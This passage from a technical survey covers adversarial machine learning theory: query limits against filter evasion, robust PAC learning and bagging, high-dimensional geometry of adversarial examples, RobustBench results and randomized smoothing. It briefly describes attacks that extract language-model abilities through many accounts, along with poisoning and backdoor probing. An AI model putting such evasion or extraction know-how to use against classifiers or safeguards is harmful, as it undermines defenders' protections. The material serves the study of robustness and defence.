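A provider can limit how many test messages each account receives. At 100 a day, one account would need 90 days to make the 9,000 queries used by the attack that needs the fewest in Lowd and Meek's table, but 90 accounts could make them in a day. Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, cites a much larger case. In February 2026 Anthropic attributed about 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three competitors trying to copy the model's abilities. Each account made under 700 exchanges on average, so a limit on each account helps only if new accounts are expensive or the provider can link accounts run by the same attacker.

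Hiding a filter's features gives only limited protection. The attackers with 1,000 random words could alter only about 0.3% of the features in Lowd and Meek's filters, yet they evaded naive Bayes by changing a median of 31 words, compared with 23 for attackers with the full dictionary. They also needed far fewer queries, because they had fewer words to try. Hidden features can still hinder a real attacker, who has to send an actual email and, as Nelson and colleagues point out, may not know how to write one that produces the desired feature values. In a related result, *The Cost of Compression* (2025) gives an attack on systems that estimate the length of a vector from a compressed summary of it. The attack succeeds however the system answers, and the number of queries grows as the square of the summary's size.

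Random answers help little if the filter generates new ones for each query. Suppose it reverses 20% of its verdicts at random. An attacker who sends each query 25 times and takes the majority verdict will be wrong less than once in 2,000 cases. The defence multiplies the attacker's work by 25, but also gives ordinary users a wrong verdict 20% of the time. *ADS-C* (2026), a defence against copying classifiers, fixes the random change for each input, so repeating a query reveals nothing new, but the same inputs always get wrong answers.

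Głuch and Urbanke also describe a defence that uses randomness to make the boundary less predictable, while at most doubling the classifier's error. It guarantees that evasion takes on the order of k queries only if the attacker's changes are limited to about 1/(k√d) of the distance between the classes. With d = 100 features and k = 100, that is a thousandth of the distance, far less than most spammers would need.

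A filter can also force an attacker to make more queries by revealing less in each answer. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) shows that the number of queries must be at least the information the attacker needs divided by the information each answer reveals. To identify one of a million equally likely filters with 99% confidence, an attacker needs about 19 bits. A yes-or-no verdict reveals at most one bit, so this takes at least 19 queries, while a numerical score could reveal much more per query. The paper also states a bound of log₂(1/ε) divided by the bits per answer for yes-or-no secrets, but this cannot hold in general, since one answer may reveal such a secret outright. In the paper's experiments on seven language models, attacks took about 1,000 queries when the attacker saw only the answer, about 100 when the attacker also saw the probabilities of its words, and a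 few dozen when the attacker saw the model's full reasoning.

Successive answers may repeat the same information, so the number of bits does not determine the number of queries. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) studies queries meant to find which of H candidates is a backdoor's victim. It constructs two families of problems in which every query produces the same distribution of labels, yet one family takes on the order of log H queries and the other on the order of H. The difference disappears if the classifier reveals only whether it returned the backdoor's target label.

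Even a refusal to give a verdict can help an attacker. Gaikwad compares a fraud filter that sends random transactions to human review with one that sends those closest to its boundary. Reviewing the closest cases is better against an attacker who already knows the boundary and wants to slip just past it, but it helps one who is still looking, because each review reveals that the boundary is near. Locating the boundary to accuracy ε takes on the order of d·log(1/ε) queries when the closest cases are reviewed, compared with d/ε under random review in the worst case. For d = 101 and ε = 0.01, that is about 670 queries compared with 10,100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But for linear filters and many common data distributions, the gap disappears because the attacker can find the boundary almost as quickly from the ordinary verdicts.

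Lowd and Meek left open whether what an attacker learns about a filter would still be useful later. Frequent retraining might make that knowledge outdated, but it also exposes the filter to poisoning.

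## The sample cost of robustness to perturbed inputs

Limits on queries only slow an attacker's search for an input that gets past the classifier. A defender would rather have a classifier that labels every altered version of an input correctly, so that the search finds nothing. Two papers from 2026 proved that, in the worst case, learning such a classifier takes no more training examples than learning an ordinary one, up to a constant factor, even though it must label far more inputs correctly. The learners that achieve this take a vote among many classifiers. For some concept classes, no learner that outputs a single member of the class can succeed at all.

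### Robust error

As in online learning, a perturbation map specifies which altered versions of each input an attacker may submit. For images, theorists often let the attacker change each pixel by up to a small amount. For malware, the map might allow any rewrite of a program that does the same damage.

A classifier's robust error is the probability that it mislabels at least one permitted change to a random example from D. Suppose a linear filter mislabels 1% of messages, and another 4% are close enough to its boundary that a permitted change moves them across. The filter's error is 1%, but its robust error is 5%.

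Robust PAC learning uses Valiant's criterion with robust error in place of ordinary error. In the realizable setting, some classifier in the class therefore has zero robust error.

The natural learner is robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), which chooses the member of the class with the fewest robust errors on the training examples. Engineers approximate it with adversarial training, in which an attack algorithm alters the training examples and the classifier learns from the altered versions.

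### The adversarial VC dimension

ERM works because a class of finite VC dimension can produce only a limited number of labellings on a large sample. For RERM, what matters is how many patterns of robust errors the class can produce. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, gave each classifier a third output, "always wrong", for inputs where the attacker can obtain either label. They defined the adversarial VC dimension as the largest number of labelled examples on which a class can produce every pattern of robust errors. If this dimension is v, on the order of (v·log(v/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough for RERM to succeed in the agnostic setting.

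For linear classifiers, the adversarial VC dimension equals the ordinary one if the attacker can move an input only a limited distance, under any usual distance measure. A linear rule makes a robust error when an example lies on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. If the weights are scaled suitably, the distance to the boundary is a linear function of the weights and the threshold, so requiring a minimum distance does not increase the dimension. Linear classifiers on 100 features therefore still have an adversarial VC dimension of 101.

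Other classes behave very differently. One example, defined on points with whole-number coordinates, is the class in which each rule labels exactly one point "attack" and all others "normal". Its VC dimension is 1, because no rule labels two points "attack". If the attacker can change every coordinate by up to 1, a rule makes a robust error on every normal example within that distance of the point it labels "attack".

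In the plane, rules of this kind can produce every pattern of robust errors on the two normal examples (−1, 1) and (1, −1). A rule with its special point at (0, 0) makes a robust error on both, one at (1, 1) on neither, one at (0, 1) only on the first, and one at (1, 0) only on the second. The adversarial VC dimension is therefore at least 2, and the same construction in v dimensions makes it at least v. Cullina and colleagues concluded that an attacker can slow learning as well as raise the lowest achievable error. But their theorem gives only an upper bound for RERM, so it left open whether another learner could do better.

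An attacker can also make learning easier. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) gives the example of an attacker who can turn any input into any other. Only the two constant classifiers are then worth considering, so in the realizable setting the learner needs only one example to tell which is right, even if the class contains every possible classifier.

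### A class that defeats every proper learner

Montasser and colleagues showed in 2019 that robust learning can be impossible for any proper learner, even when the class has a VC dimension of 1. They constructed a class and a perturbation map for which no amount of data is enough, although some member of the class has zero robust error.

A small version has 300 inputs whose correct label is "normal" and whose sets of permitted alterations do not overlap. Every classifier in the class labels the 300 inputs themselves correctly, but for 100 of them it labels one altered version "attack". The class contains one classifier for each choice of 100 inputs, and no two classifiers mislabel the same altered version. This keeps the VC dimension at 1, because the classifiers never give two altered inputs all four combinations of labels.

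Suppose D draws uniformly from 200 of the 300 inputs. One classifier has all its flaws on the 100 unused inputs, so its robust error is zero. A proper learner must find this classifier, or one nearly as good, from 100 training examples. It can avoid classifiers with flaws on the inputs it has seen. But any classifier it picks has 100 flaws, and D draws from at least half of the unseen inputs. On average, at least 50 flaws fall on the 200 inputs that D produces, so the robust error is at least 25%.

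More data would solve this problem, but the same construction works for any sample size m, using 3m inputs instead of 300. Montasser and colleagues combined the constructions for all sample sizes into one class that still has VC dimension 1. For any proper learner for this class and any sample size, there is a distribution on which the learner's robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

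An improper learner can easily succeed in the 300-input version by taking a majority vote among any three classifiers. No two classifiers share a flaw, so the vote labels every permitted alteration correctly.

The failure occurs only when each input can have an unlimited number of alterations. If each input has at most k alterations, RERM needs on the order of d·log(k)/ε examples in the realizable setting, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. The log k factor, about 14 for a million alterations, is unavoidable for some proper learners. The class is also artificial, and Montasser and colleagues left open whether any neural networks of practical interest have the same gap between proper and improper learners.

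### The first general learner

The 2019 paper also proved that an improper learner can robustly learn any class of finite VC dimension, whatever the perturbation map. The learner runs RERM on every small subset of the training data and combines the resulting classifiers by boosting, which adds classifiers one at a time and gives more weight to inputs that the earlier ones got wrong. The final vote is correct on every permitted alteration of every training example.

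In the realizable setting, this learner needs on the order of d·d*/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. Here d* is the dual VC dimension, which exchanges the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers such that, for any division of the set into two groups, there is an input that all the classifiers in the first group and none in the second label "attack". For linear classifiers d* equals d, but for some classes it is as large as 2^(d+1) − 1.

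With d = 10, d* can therefore be 2,047. For a robust error of 1%, the 2019 bound is then about 30 million examples, compared with 1,300 for ordinary learning with 95% confidence, both up to constant factors. The learner also made on the order of m^d calls to RERM, which is about 10^40 calls with d = 10 and m = 10,000 training examples.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022) showed in *Adversarially Robust Learning* that the 2019 learner was far from optimal. They found an optimal learner for every combination of class and perturbation map, and a new dimension that determines which combinations are learnable. They conjectured that this dimension is never much larger than the VC dimension, but the exponential bound remained the best known for another four years.

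### The same rate as ordinary learning

In August 2026, Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved the conjecture. In the realizable setting, on the order of

(d + log(1/δ))/ε

examples are enough for any perturbation map. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved the same bound independently and published it in September. No learner can beat this rate for every map, because one possible map allows no alterations at all, which is ordinary PAC learning.

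Hanneke and Shaeiri also settled the agnostic setting, where the rate is again the ordinary one, (d + log(1/δ))/ε². Montasser's agnostic bound has an extra factor of log² m, where m is the number of training examples. Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound also improves when the best classifier in the class is nearly robust. If that classifier has a robust error of R, the learner's excess is on the order of

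√(R·(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m

For the 100-feature classifier with 104,000 examples and R = 1%, this is about 0.4 percentage points, times a constant. The general agnostic formula gives 3.2 points for the same data.

Both papers use bagging, the voting method that also achieves the optimal rate in ordinary learning. Voting helps because the attacker must choose the same altered input for every classifier. Each classifier produced by RERM may be wrong on some alteration of many inputs, as in the construction with 300 inputs, where each classifier has 100 flaws. But different training samples lead to different flaws, so an alteration that fools one classifier usually fools few of the others, and the attacker must fool at least half of them.

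### Binomial bagging and its proof

Hanneke and Shaeiri's method, which they call binomial bagging, keeps each training example independently with probability 1/2 and runs RERM on the examples it keeps. In its ideal form, the method runs RERM on each of the 2^m subsets of the m training examples and takes a majority vote. Their proof for the realizable setting uses little more than counting.

In the proof, the learner trains on all but one training example and then faces an attack on the one left out. Let q be the number of training examples for which the vote makes a robust error when that example is left out. The aim is to show that q is at most 60d, however large m is. For each of these q examples, fix one permitted alteration that the vote gets wrong, and call it the example's witness.

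For each of the q witnesses, exactly half of the 2^m subsets omit it, and the classifiers from those subsets voted on its label. The vote was wrong, so at least half of those classifiers, and hence at least a quarter of all 2^m, mislabel the witness. The average classifier therefore mislabels at least q/4 of the q witnesses. No classifier can mislabel more than q, so if a fraction p of the classifiers mislabel at least q/5 witnesses, the average is at most pq + (1 − p)q/5. For this to be at least q/4, p must be at least 1/16.

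The second half of the proof shows that so many mistakes are impossible if q is large. Each classifier produces a pattern of right and wrong answers on the q witnesses. Because the class has VC dimension d, it can produce at most (eq/d)^d such patterns when q is at least d, where e is about 2.718. The classifiers with at least q/5 mistakes, of which there are at least 2^m/16, share these patterns. Some single pattern with at least q/5 mistakes must therefore come from at least

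2^m / (16·(eq/d)^d)

different subsets.

But RERM makes no robust errors on the examples it was trained on, since some classifier in the class makes none. If a classifier mislabels an example's witness, that example was not in its subset. All the subsets that produce the same pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples. At most 2^(m − q/5) subsets do so. Comparing the two counts gives

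2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d

The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only polynomially. At q = 60d, the left side is 4,096^d and the right side is about 16·163^d, which is smaller for every d. The inequality fails there and for all larger q, so q is less than 60d.

The perturbation map matters in this argument only in the choice of witnesses. Once they are fixed, the proof deals with q ordinary inputs and an ordinary VC dimension. If the attacker is permitted more alterations, there are more witnesses to choose from, but the count in the proof is the same.

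In the agnostic setting, RERM may make robust errors even on its training examples, so the last step fails. Hanneke and Shaeiri's agnostic learner raises an alarm when the share of classifiers voting "attack" reaches a threshold, which it chooses using separate data instead of fixing it at one half.

The counting argument also shows when a single classifier can replace the vote. For some classes, there is a number k such that, given any collection of classifiers in the class, a single classifier in the class matches their majority vote wherever fewer than a fraction 1/k of them disagree with it. A proper learner can then output that single classifier, and it needs on the order of (k·d·log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples. Proper learners fail on the 2019 construction because no such k exists for it.

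### What the constant implies

If the training examples are independent draws from D, an example left out of training has the same distribution as a new one. The expected robust error of a vote trained on m − 1 examples is therefore at most 60d/m. For the 100-feature classifier, d is 101 and 60d is 6,060, so about 606,000 examples are enough to bring the expected robust error down to 1%.

The constant 60 is large partly because it must also hold for classes with d = 1. Solving the proof's inequality for d = 101 gives about 33d, which lowers the requirement to about 330,000 examples. The finite-class calculation gave roughly 450,000 examples for ordinary learning of the same linear rules, so the guarantee is no weaker than other explicit ones. The requirement is an upper limit for the hardest distribution and map, and a designer facing an easier problem may need far fewer examples.

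The figure of 606,000 bounds the error on average over training samples, while PAC learning requires a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ. To get one, Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner computes a separate vote from the first t examples for every t between about m/4 and m − 1, then takes a majority vote among them. If the final vote mislabels an altered input, at least half of the separate votes do too. The final robust error is therefore at most twice the average robust error of the separate votes, and that average is close to its expected value with high probability.

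For linear classifiers and attackers who can move inputs only a limited distance, the theorem adds little, because the adversarial VC dimension is already 101 and plain RERM is enough to learn. The theorem matters more for classes whose adversarial VC dimension is much larger than d, and for perturbation maps that can't be defined by a distance. It is also of little use for very large classes. If a neural network had a VC dimension of one million, the bound 60d/m would guarantee a robust error of 1% only with six billion examples.

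### How many times a learner must run RERM

No computer can train 2^606,000 classifiers, but training on a random selection of subsets can approximate the full vote. The selection has to be large enough to make the vote shares accurate at every possible input at once, because the attacker can choose any input. Montasser showed that on the order of d* + log(1/δ) calls to RERM are enough, where d* is the dual VC dimension. These calls can all run in parallel, unlike those in boosting.

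Montasser cites recent proofs that, in ordinary learning, a majority vote among only three classifiers trained by ERM achieves the optimal rate. But he proved that robust learning can require many calls to RERM. For every d, there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 for which any learner that makes fewer than d* calls can have a robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however many training examples it has. When d = 10, for example, 2,046 calls may be too few.

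The proof concerns a learner that can explore the class only through the classifiers that RERM returns. So many classifiers fit the training data that RERM is unlikely to return the truly robust one. If the learner has received fewer than d* classifiers, there are two altered inputs with opposite correct labels to which each of these classifiers assigns the same label. One classifier may label both inputs "attack", while another may label both "normal". The learner has almost no information about which input is the attack, so it is wrong about half the time, whether it combines the classifiers by a vote or in some other way.

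This bound limits general-purpose methods that wrap around adversarial training. A learner designed for one class could use knowledge of that class. The bound is no obstacle for linear classifiers, since d* is only 101 on 100 features. For a deep network, even a few hundred rounds of adversarial training can take a lot of compute. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether voting among a modest number of adversarially trained networks would improve robustness in practice.

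### Conditions on the guarantee

The learner has to know the perturbation map, since RERM checks every permitted alteration of each training example. A limit on pixel changes is easy to write down, but "every image that looks the same to a person" and "every rewording that still sells the product" are not. The theorem's guarantee does not cover attacks that use alterations outside the map.

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies a learner that does not know which alterations are permitted but can query a perfect attacker. Given a classifier and an example, the attacker either produces a permitted alteration that the classifier mislabels or confirms that none exists. A class is learnable in this way only if its Littlestone dimension is finite. Threshold rules on a real-valued score have infinite Littlestone dimension, so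 they are not learnable in this way, although their VC dimension is 1. Perfect attackers are also generally computationally infeasible. With an imperfect attacker, Montasser and colleagues could guarantee low error only against that same attacker, and only if it does not adapt.

The training examples must be independent, untampered draws from D, and the inputs that the attacker alters must also come from D. A robust error of 1% means that an attacker who receives a random input can disguise it successfully 1% of the time. A spammer who can choose among many messages may look for the ones that can be disguised and send only those. Robust error accounts for the worst-case alteration of each input, which the ordinary PAC guarantee does not, but it shares that guarantee's weakness of averaging over the inputs from which the attacker starts.

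RERM may be intractable. Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019) proved in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* that it is intractable for rules based on quadratic polynomials, which ordinary learners can handle in polynomial time. Adversarial training cannot fully replace RERM in the counting argument, which requires each classifier to be correct on every permitted alteration of its training examples. Adversarial training covers only the alterations that its attack algorithm finds.

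Finally, the theorem compares the learner with the best classifier in the class, which may also have a high robust error. If every classifier in the class has a robust error of at least 40%, a learner that reaches 41% meets the criterion with ε = 0.01. Changing the class may not help, because if an "attack" input and a "normal" input can both be altered into the same third input, any classifier makes a robust error on at least one of them.

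The equal rates also apply only to the hardest distribution for each kind of learning. On an easier distribution, ordinary learning may need very few examples while robust learning can need many more, as happens with some simple models of high-dimensional data.

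## Image classifiers and the geometry of high-dimensional data

Most research on altered inputs has used image classifiers, and some theorists have argued that geometry makes these classifiers unavoidably vulnerable to imperceptible changes. An image is a list of thousands of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In such a space, almost every input can lie close to one that the classifier gets wrong, even if the classifier rarely makes mistakes. Theorists have proved this for several simple kinds of data, but the evidence that it explains failures on real photographs is much weaker.

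### How a rare error can be close to almost every input

The squares of the n coordinates of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n and a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n. In 500 dimensions that is about 0.045. A plane through the centre divides the sphere into halves, and nearly every point in one half is at most a few times 0.045 away from the other half.

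Dividing the sphere along a more complicated boundary does not help. By an isoperimetric inequality, a half-sphere has the fewest points near it of all sets that cover half the sphere. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use this fact to bound how much of the sphere lies within a distance r of any set that covers at least half of it. The share is at least

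1 − 0.63·e^(−(n−1)r²/2)

In three dimensions, the points within 0.1 of a half-sphere cover 55% of the surface. In 500 dimensions they cover at least 94.8%, and the points within 0.2 cover at least 99.997%. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure.

A much smaller set can also be close to most points. A set covering 1% of the sphere is as far as possible from the rest when it is a round cap. In 500 dimensions, such a cap contains every point whose first coordinate exceeds 0.104. Most points have a first coordinate near zero, so they need to move only about 0.1 to enter the cap.

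Random changes of this size rarely reach the cap, because only about 1/√n of a random change's length points toward it, where n is the number of dimensions. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proves that random noise must be larger than a deliberately chosen change by a factor proportional to √n to fool a linear classifier. A classifier can therefore withstand a lot of random noise and still be easy to attack.

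### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested the argument on artificial data where they knew every correct label. Each input was a random point in 500 dimensions, on a sphere of radius 1 or 1.3, and the classifier had to tell which sphere the point was on. A neural network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones.

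They then searched for errors by moving points along their own sphere, so that the correct label never changed. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was 0.18 away on average. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that if a classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where Φ⁻¹(q) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q. In 500 dimensions, with an error rate of 1%, the average distance is at most 0.104. Doubling this limit requires cutting the error rate 6,000-fold, to about 1.7 in a million. The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the average distance was close to the limit.

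The limit applies only to classifiers that make errors, so the task is still possible. One of the designs has a boundary that is always an ellipsoid, described by 500 coefficients, and it makes no errors if every coefficient is between 0.59 and 1. With 50 million training points, all its coefficients were in this range. With one million, most were outside it, but the classifier still made no errors on 20 million test points. On a typical point, the coefficients that are too high and those that are too low cancel out. An attacker can prevent this by moving the point towards directions where the coefficients are all too high or all too low.

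*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that solves the task with a modest amount of data. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart. Linking every pair of points closer than a threshold just above 1.41 joins the inner points into one cluster and leaves the outer points isolated. Moving one point slightly does not change this pattern.

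### General theorems and their assumptions

Shafahi and colleagues extended the argument to any classifier on a sphere or a cube. The cube is the more realistic case, since each number in an image has a minimum and a maximum, which can be scaled to 0 and 1. Their theorem applies to any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random image from that class is either mislabelled or within distance r of an image with a different label, with probability at least

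1 − U·e^(−2πr²)/(2πr)

where U is the class's highest probability density, compared with a density of 1 for images spread evenly over the cube. If U = 1, a change of length 1 is enough for 99.97% of images. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, contains 3,072 numbers, so the diagonal of its cube is about 55. A change of length 1 spread evenly over the image alters each number by less than 2% of its range.

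The theorem therefore assumes that U is not too large, but even simple classes can violate this assumption. Suppose one class contains dark images, with every number drawn at random from the lower half of its range, and the other contains bright images, with every number drawn from the upper half. Each class then has U = 2^3072, and the theorem guarantees nothing for changes shorter than about 18. A classifier that averages all the numbers in an image withstands changes of almost 14.

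The theorem is also weak when the attacker may alter every number, but each only slightly. If a classifier uses only one number, an attacker who can alter it by 3% of its range can move an image across the boundary only if the image is within 3% of that range from it. Shafahi and colleagues note that such examples make their bound nearly tight, so a better proof would not remove the weakness. Their result is stronger for attackers who can alter a few numbers by any amount. If U = 1, changing 128 of the 3,072 numbers is enough to make the classifier mislabel 99% of images.

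In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) proved that if a classifier makes some errors, almost all inputs are close to one it misclassifies. The result holds for any distribution with concentration of measure, meaning that almost all inputs lie close to any set with probability at least one half. The proof uses this property twice. If half of all inputs were far from the error region, almost all inputs would be close to that half, including some in the error region, which is a contradiction. So more than half of all inputs are close to the error region, and applying concentration again shows that almost all inputs are only slightly further away.

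Inputs with statistically independent features satisfy the assumption. If a classifier with 10,000 such features has an error of 1%, an attacker can make it fail on 99% of inputs by changing at most 304 features. Real features, such as the words in an email, are rarely independent.

Theorists usually assume that training examples are independent, so Mahloujifar and colleagues also apply their argument to poisoning. Suppose a deterministic learner trains on 10,000 examples and has a 1% chance of mislabelling a particular input. An attacker who sees the whole training set can raise that chance to 99% by replacing at most 304 examples with other correctly labelled ones.

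### Whether natural images meet the assumptions

Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether natural images have concentration of measure. There are good reasons to doubt that they have enough of it to explain the observed failures. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so real images occupy a tiny part of the cube, where their density is very high.

Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The region contained 1% of the images, and the average distance from an image to the region was 6.59. For an ordinary neural network with a similar error rate, 0.7%, the average distance to the nearest error was 1.3. Digits vary much more in a few directions than in others, so an error region at the extreme of one of those directions is far from most images. The geometry of MNIST therefore allows a classifier with this error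 rate to be about five times as robust as the ordinary network.

A large number of dimensions does not by itself make classifiers more vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues considered replacing each pixel of a digit with a square block of identical pixels. With two-by-two blocks, the image has four times as many dimensions, but its length and the length of the change needed to fool every possible classifier both only double. They suspected that the complexity of the images matters more. CIFAR-10 images have about as many dimensions as digits enlarged in this way, but classifiers for them were far more vulnerable, even after adversarial training. This comparison is suggestive, but it does not show how much of the vulnerability comes from the data and how much from weaknesses in the training method.

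Some vulnerability comes from the rule a classifier has learned. Fawzi and colleagues give an example in which each image contains either a vertical or a horizontal line, and the images with a vertical line are very slightly brighter. A linear classifier cannot recognize the direction of the line, but it can label every image correctly by its brightness. An imperceptible change in brightness then reverses the label. In their example with four-pixel images, a quadratic classifier could use the line's direction, and only a clearly visible change fooled it.

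### Extra examples for robustness

Even if a robust classifier exists, learning it may take more data than learning an ordinary one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) for two classes whose inputs are normally distributed around opposite averages. For example, suppose each input has 10,000 numbers. In one class, each number has an average of either +1 or −1, in an unknown pattern, and in the other class the signs are reversed. The noise in each number has a standard deviation of 6.

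One training example is enough for ordinary learning. The learner uses it as a template, multiplying each number in a new input by the corresponding number in the template and adding the results. The shared pattern contributes 10,000 to the total, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 3,700, so the classifier is wrong about 0.3% of the time.

Suppose an attacker can alter each number by up to 0.5. The template's entries are mostly noise, with an average size of about 4.9, and the attacker can push against all of them. This lowers the total by about 24,000, enough to reverse almost every label. If the learner averages 16 examples instead, the noise in the template falls to 1.5, so the attacker can lower the total by only about 7,300, and the robust error is below 1%.

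Schmidt and colleagues showed that about r²√n examples are enough to learn a robust classifier in this model if the attacker can alter each of n numbers by up to r. No learner can succeed with fewer than about r²√n/log n. The noise in the model grows with n, at a rate chosen so that one example is still enough for ordinary learning. For a fixed r, the number of extra examples needed for robustness therefore grows like √n.

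This is consistent with the distribution-free theorem of Hanneke and Shaeiri, which equates the number of examples needed with and without an attacker only for the hardest distributions. For linear classifiers with 10,000 features and an error of 1%, the realizable formula gives about a million examples times a constant in both cases, far more than either one example or 16.

The number of extra examples needed for robustness also depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model in which every number is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But rounding each number to +1 or −1 before classifying removes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough again. Most pixels in MNIST are almost black or almost white, so rounding works there but not on photographs, which helps explain why researchers achieved robustness on MNIST early.

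### Smooth fitting and the number of parameters

Robustness may also require a larger network. As a rule of thumb, fitting m training examples takes about m adjustable parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that fitting noisy examples smoothly takes about m·n parameters, where n is the number of dimensions. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input.

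In outline, the proof assumes that the labels are random, either +1 or −1, and that the inputs have concentration of measure, so a smooth function is close to its average on almost all inputs. The function therefore cannot often be near both +1 and −1. For at least one of these values, the probability that the function is near it is at most about e^(−n/L²), so the probability that a given function fits all m examples is at most about e^(−mn/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinct functions, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. For one of them to fit all the examples, p must be at least about mn/L², so L must be at least about √(mn/p).

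The law also requires some noise in the labels and limits on the size of the parameters. A developer can avoid its conclusion by stopping training before the network starts to fit the noise. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the concentration assumption and obtained a lower bound on L of only about √(m/p). This bound lacks the factor n that made the original law striking. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to several other kinds of data, including non-independent samples.

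Bungert, Higham and Thesing (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of artificial intelligence*, describe a theorem of Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić about networks built from a common type of unit. For any fixed design of such a network, there is a training set on which no network of that design is both accurate and stable, although a larger network is both.

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with experiments on MNIST but called the comparison highly speculative. MNIST has 60,000 training images, and they took its effective dimension to be between 15 and 150. The law then predicts that a robust network needs one to ten million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they estimated that a robust network needs 10 to 100 billion parameters.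 Robust networks at the time had at most about one billion.

### Measured robustness

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, records how well published classifiers withstand a standard set of attacks. Its main test on CIFAR-10 lets the attacker alter each of the 3,072 numbers by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. These entries show the progress up to April 2026:

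| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Network without a defence | 94.8% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Larger network and extra images, 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 50 million synthetic images, 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 300 million synthetic images, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The best classifier failed on about a quarter of the images, and the record had not improved since 2024. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench was 42.7%.

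These figures are evidence against the simplest geometric explanation. The undefended network makes slightly fewer ordinary errors than the record holder, yet its robust accuracy is zero, so its ordinary error rate cannot explain why it is so vulnerable. Geometry could explain at most part of the 20-point gap between the record holder's ordinary and robust accuracy. Another part may come from images that an attacker has made ambiguous even to people.

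The leaderboard fits the predictions about data and network size better. In a 2020 study, adding extra images to the training of the same network design raised ordinary accuracy by 5.8 points and robust accuracy by 8.7. A 2021 study trained networks of three sizes with the same 100 million synthetic images. From the smallest to the largest, ordinary accuracy rose by only 1.4 points, while robust accuracy rose from 58.5% to 66.1%. Both patterns agree with the theory, but neither confirms its particular formulas. The gains are getting smaller. The 2024 record was three points higher than the 2023 record, but it required six times as many synthetic images and a larger network.

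Robust accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard is an upper limit, because a stronger attack can only lower it. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed combination of attacks, and corrects its figures when researchers find a stronger attack. These corrections lowered one defence's robust accuracy from 71.3% to 64.2% and another's from 18.5% to 7.4%.

### Randomized smoothing

A certificate avoids this problem by proving that no change up to a given size can alter the label. One network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a proven robust accuracy of 32.2%, almost equal to the 32.6% it achieves under attack, but its accuracy on unaltered images is only 44.7%.

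Randomized smoothing is a way to obtain certificates for large networks without analysing their internal workings. The defender adds random, normally distributed noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and outputs the most common label. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise and q the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. No change shorter than

s·Φ⁻¹(q)

can alter the output. The proof considers the worst possible classifier, which is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the image by a distance r then lowers q to Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − r/s), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹, and this stays above one half as long as r is below the certified distance.

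With s = 0.5 and q = 99%, the certified distance is 1.16. An attacker on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard can make a change of length 1.74 by altering all 3,072 numbers by 8/255. The defender needs a q of at least 99.975% to certify against every such change with the same noise.

More noise increases the certified distance for a given q, but it also makes the image harder to recognize, which lowers q. The defender can only estimate q from a sample, which further limits the certified distance. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that q is above about 99.993%, which gives a certified distance of about 3.8 times s.

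This limit is severe for larger images. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and altering each by only 4/255 makes a change of length 6.1. To certify against this change with 100,000 copies, the defender needs noise with a standard deviation of at least 1.6. Each number in the image ranges only from 0 to 1, so that much noise would hide almost all of the photograph.

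## Classifiers trained by an untrusted supplier

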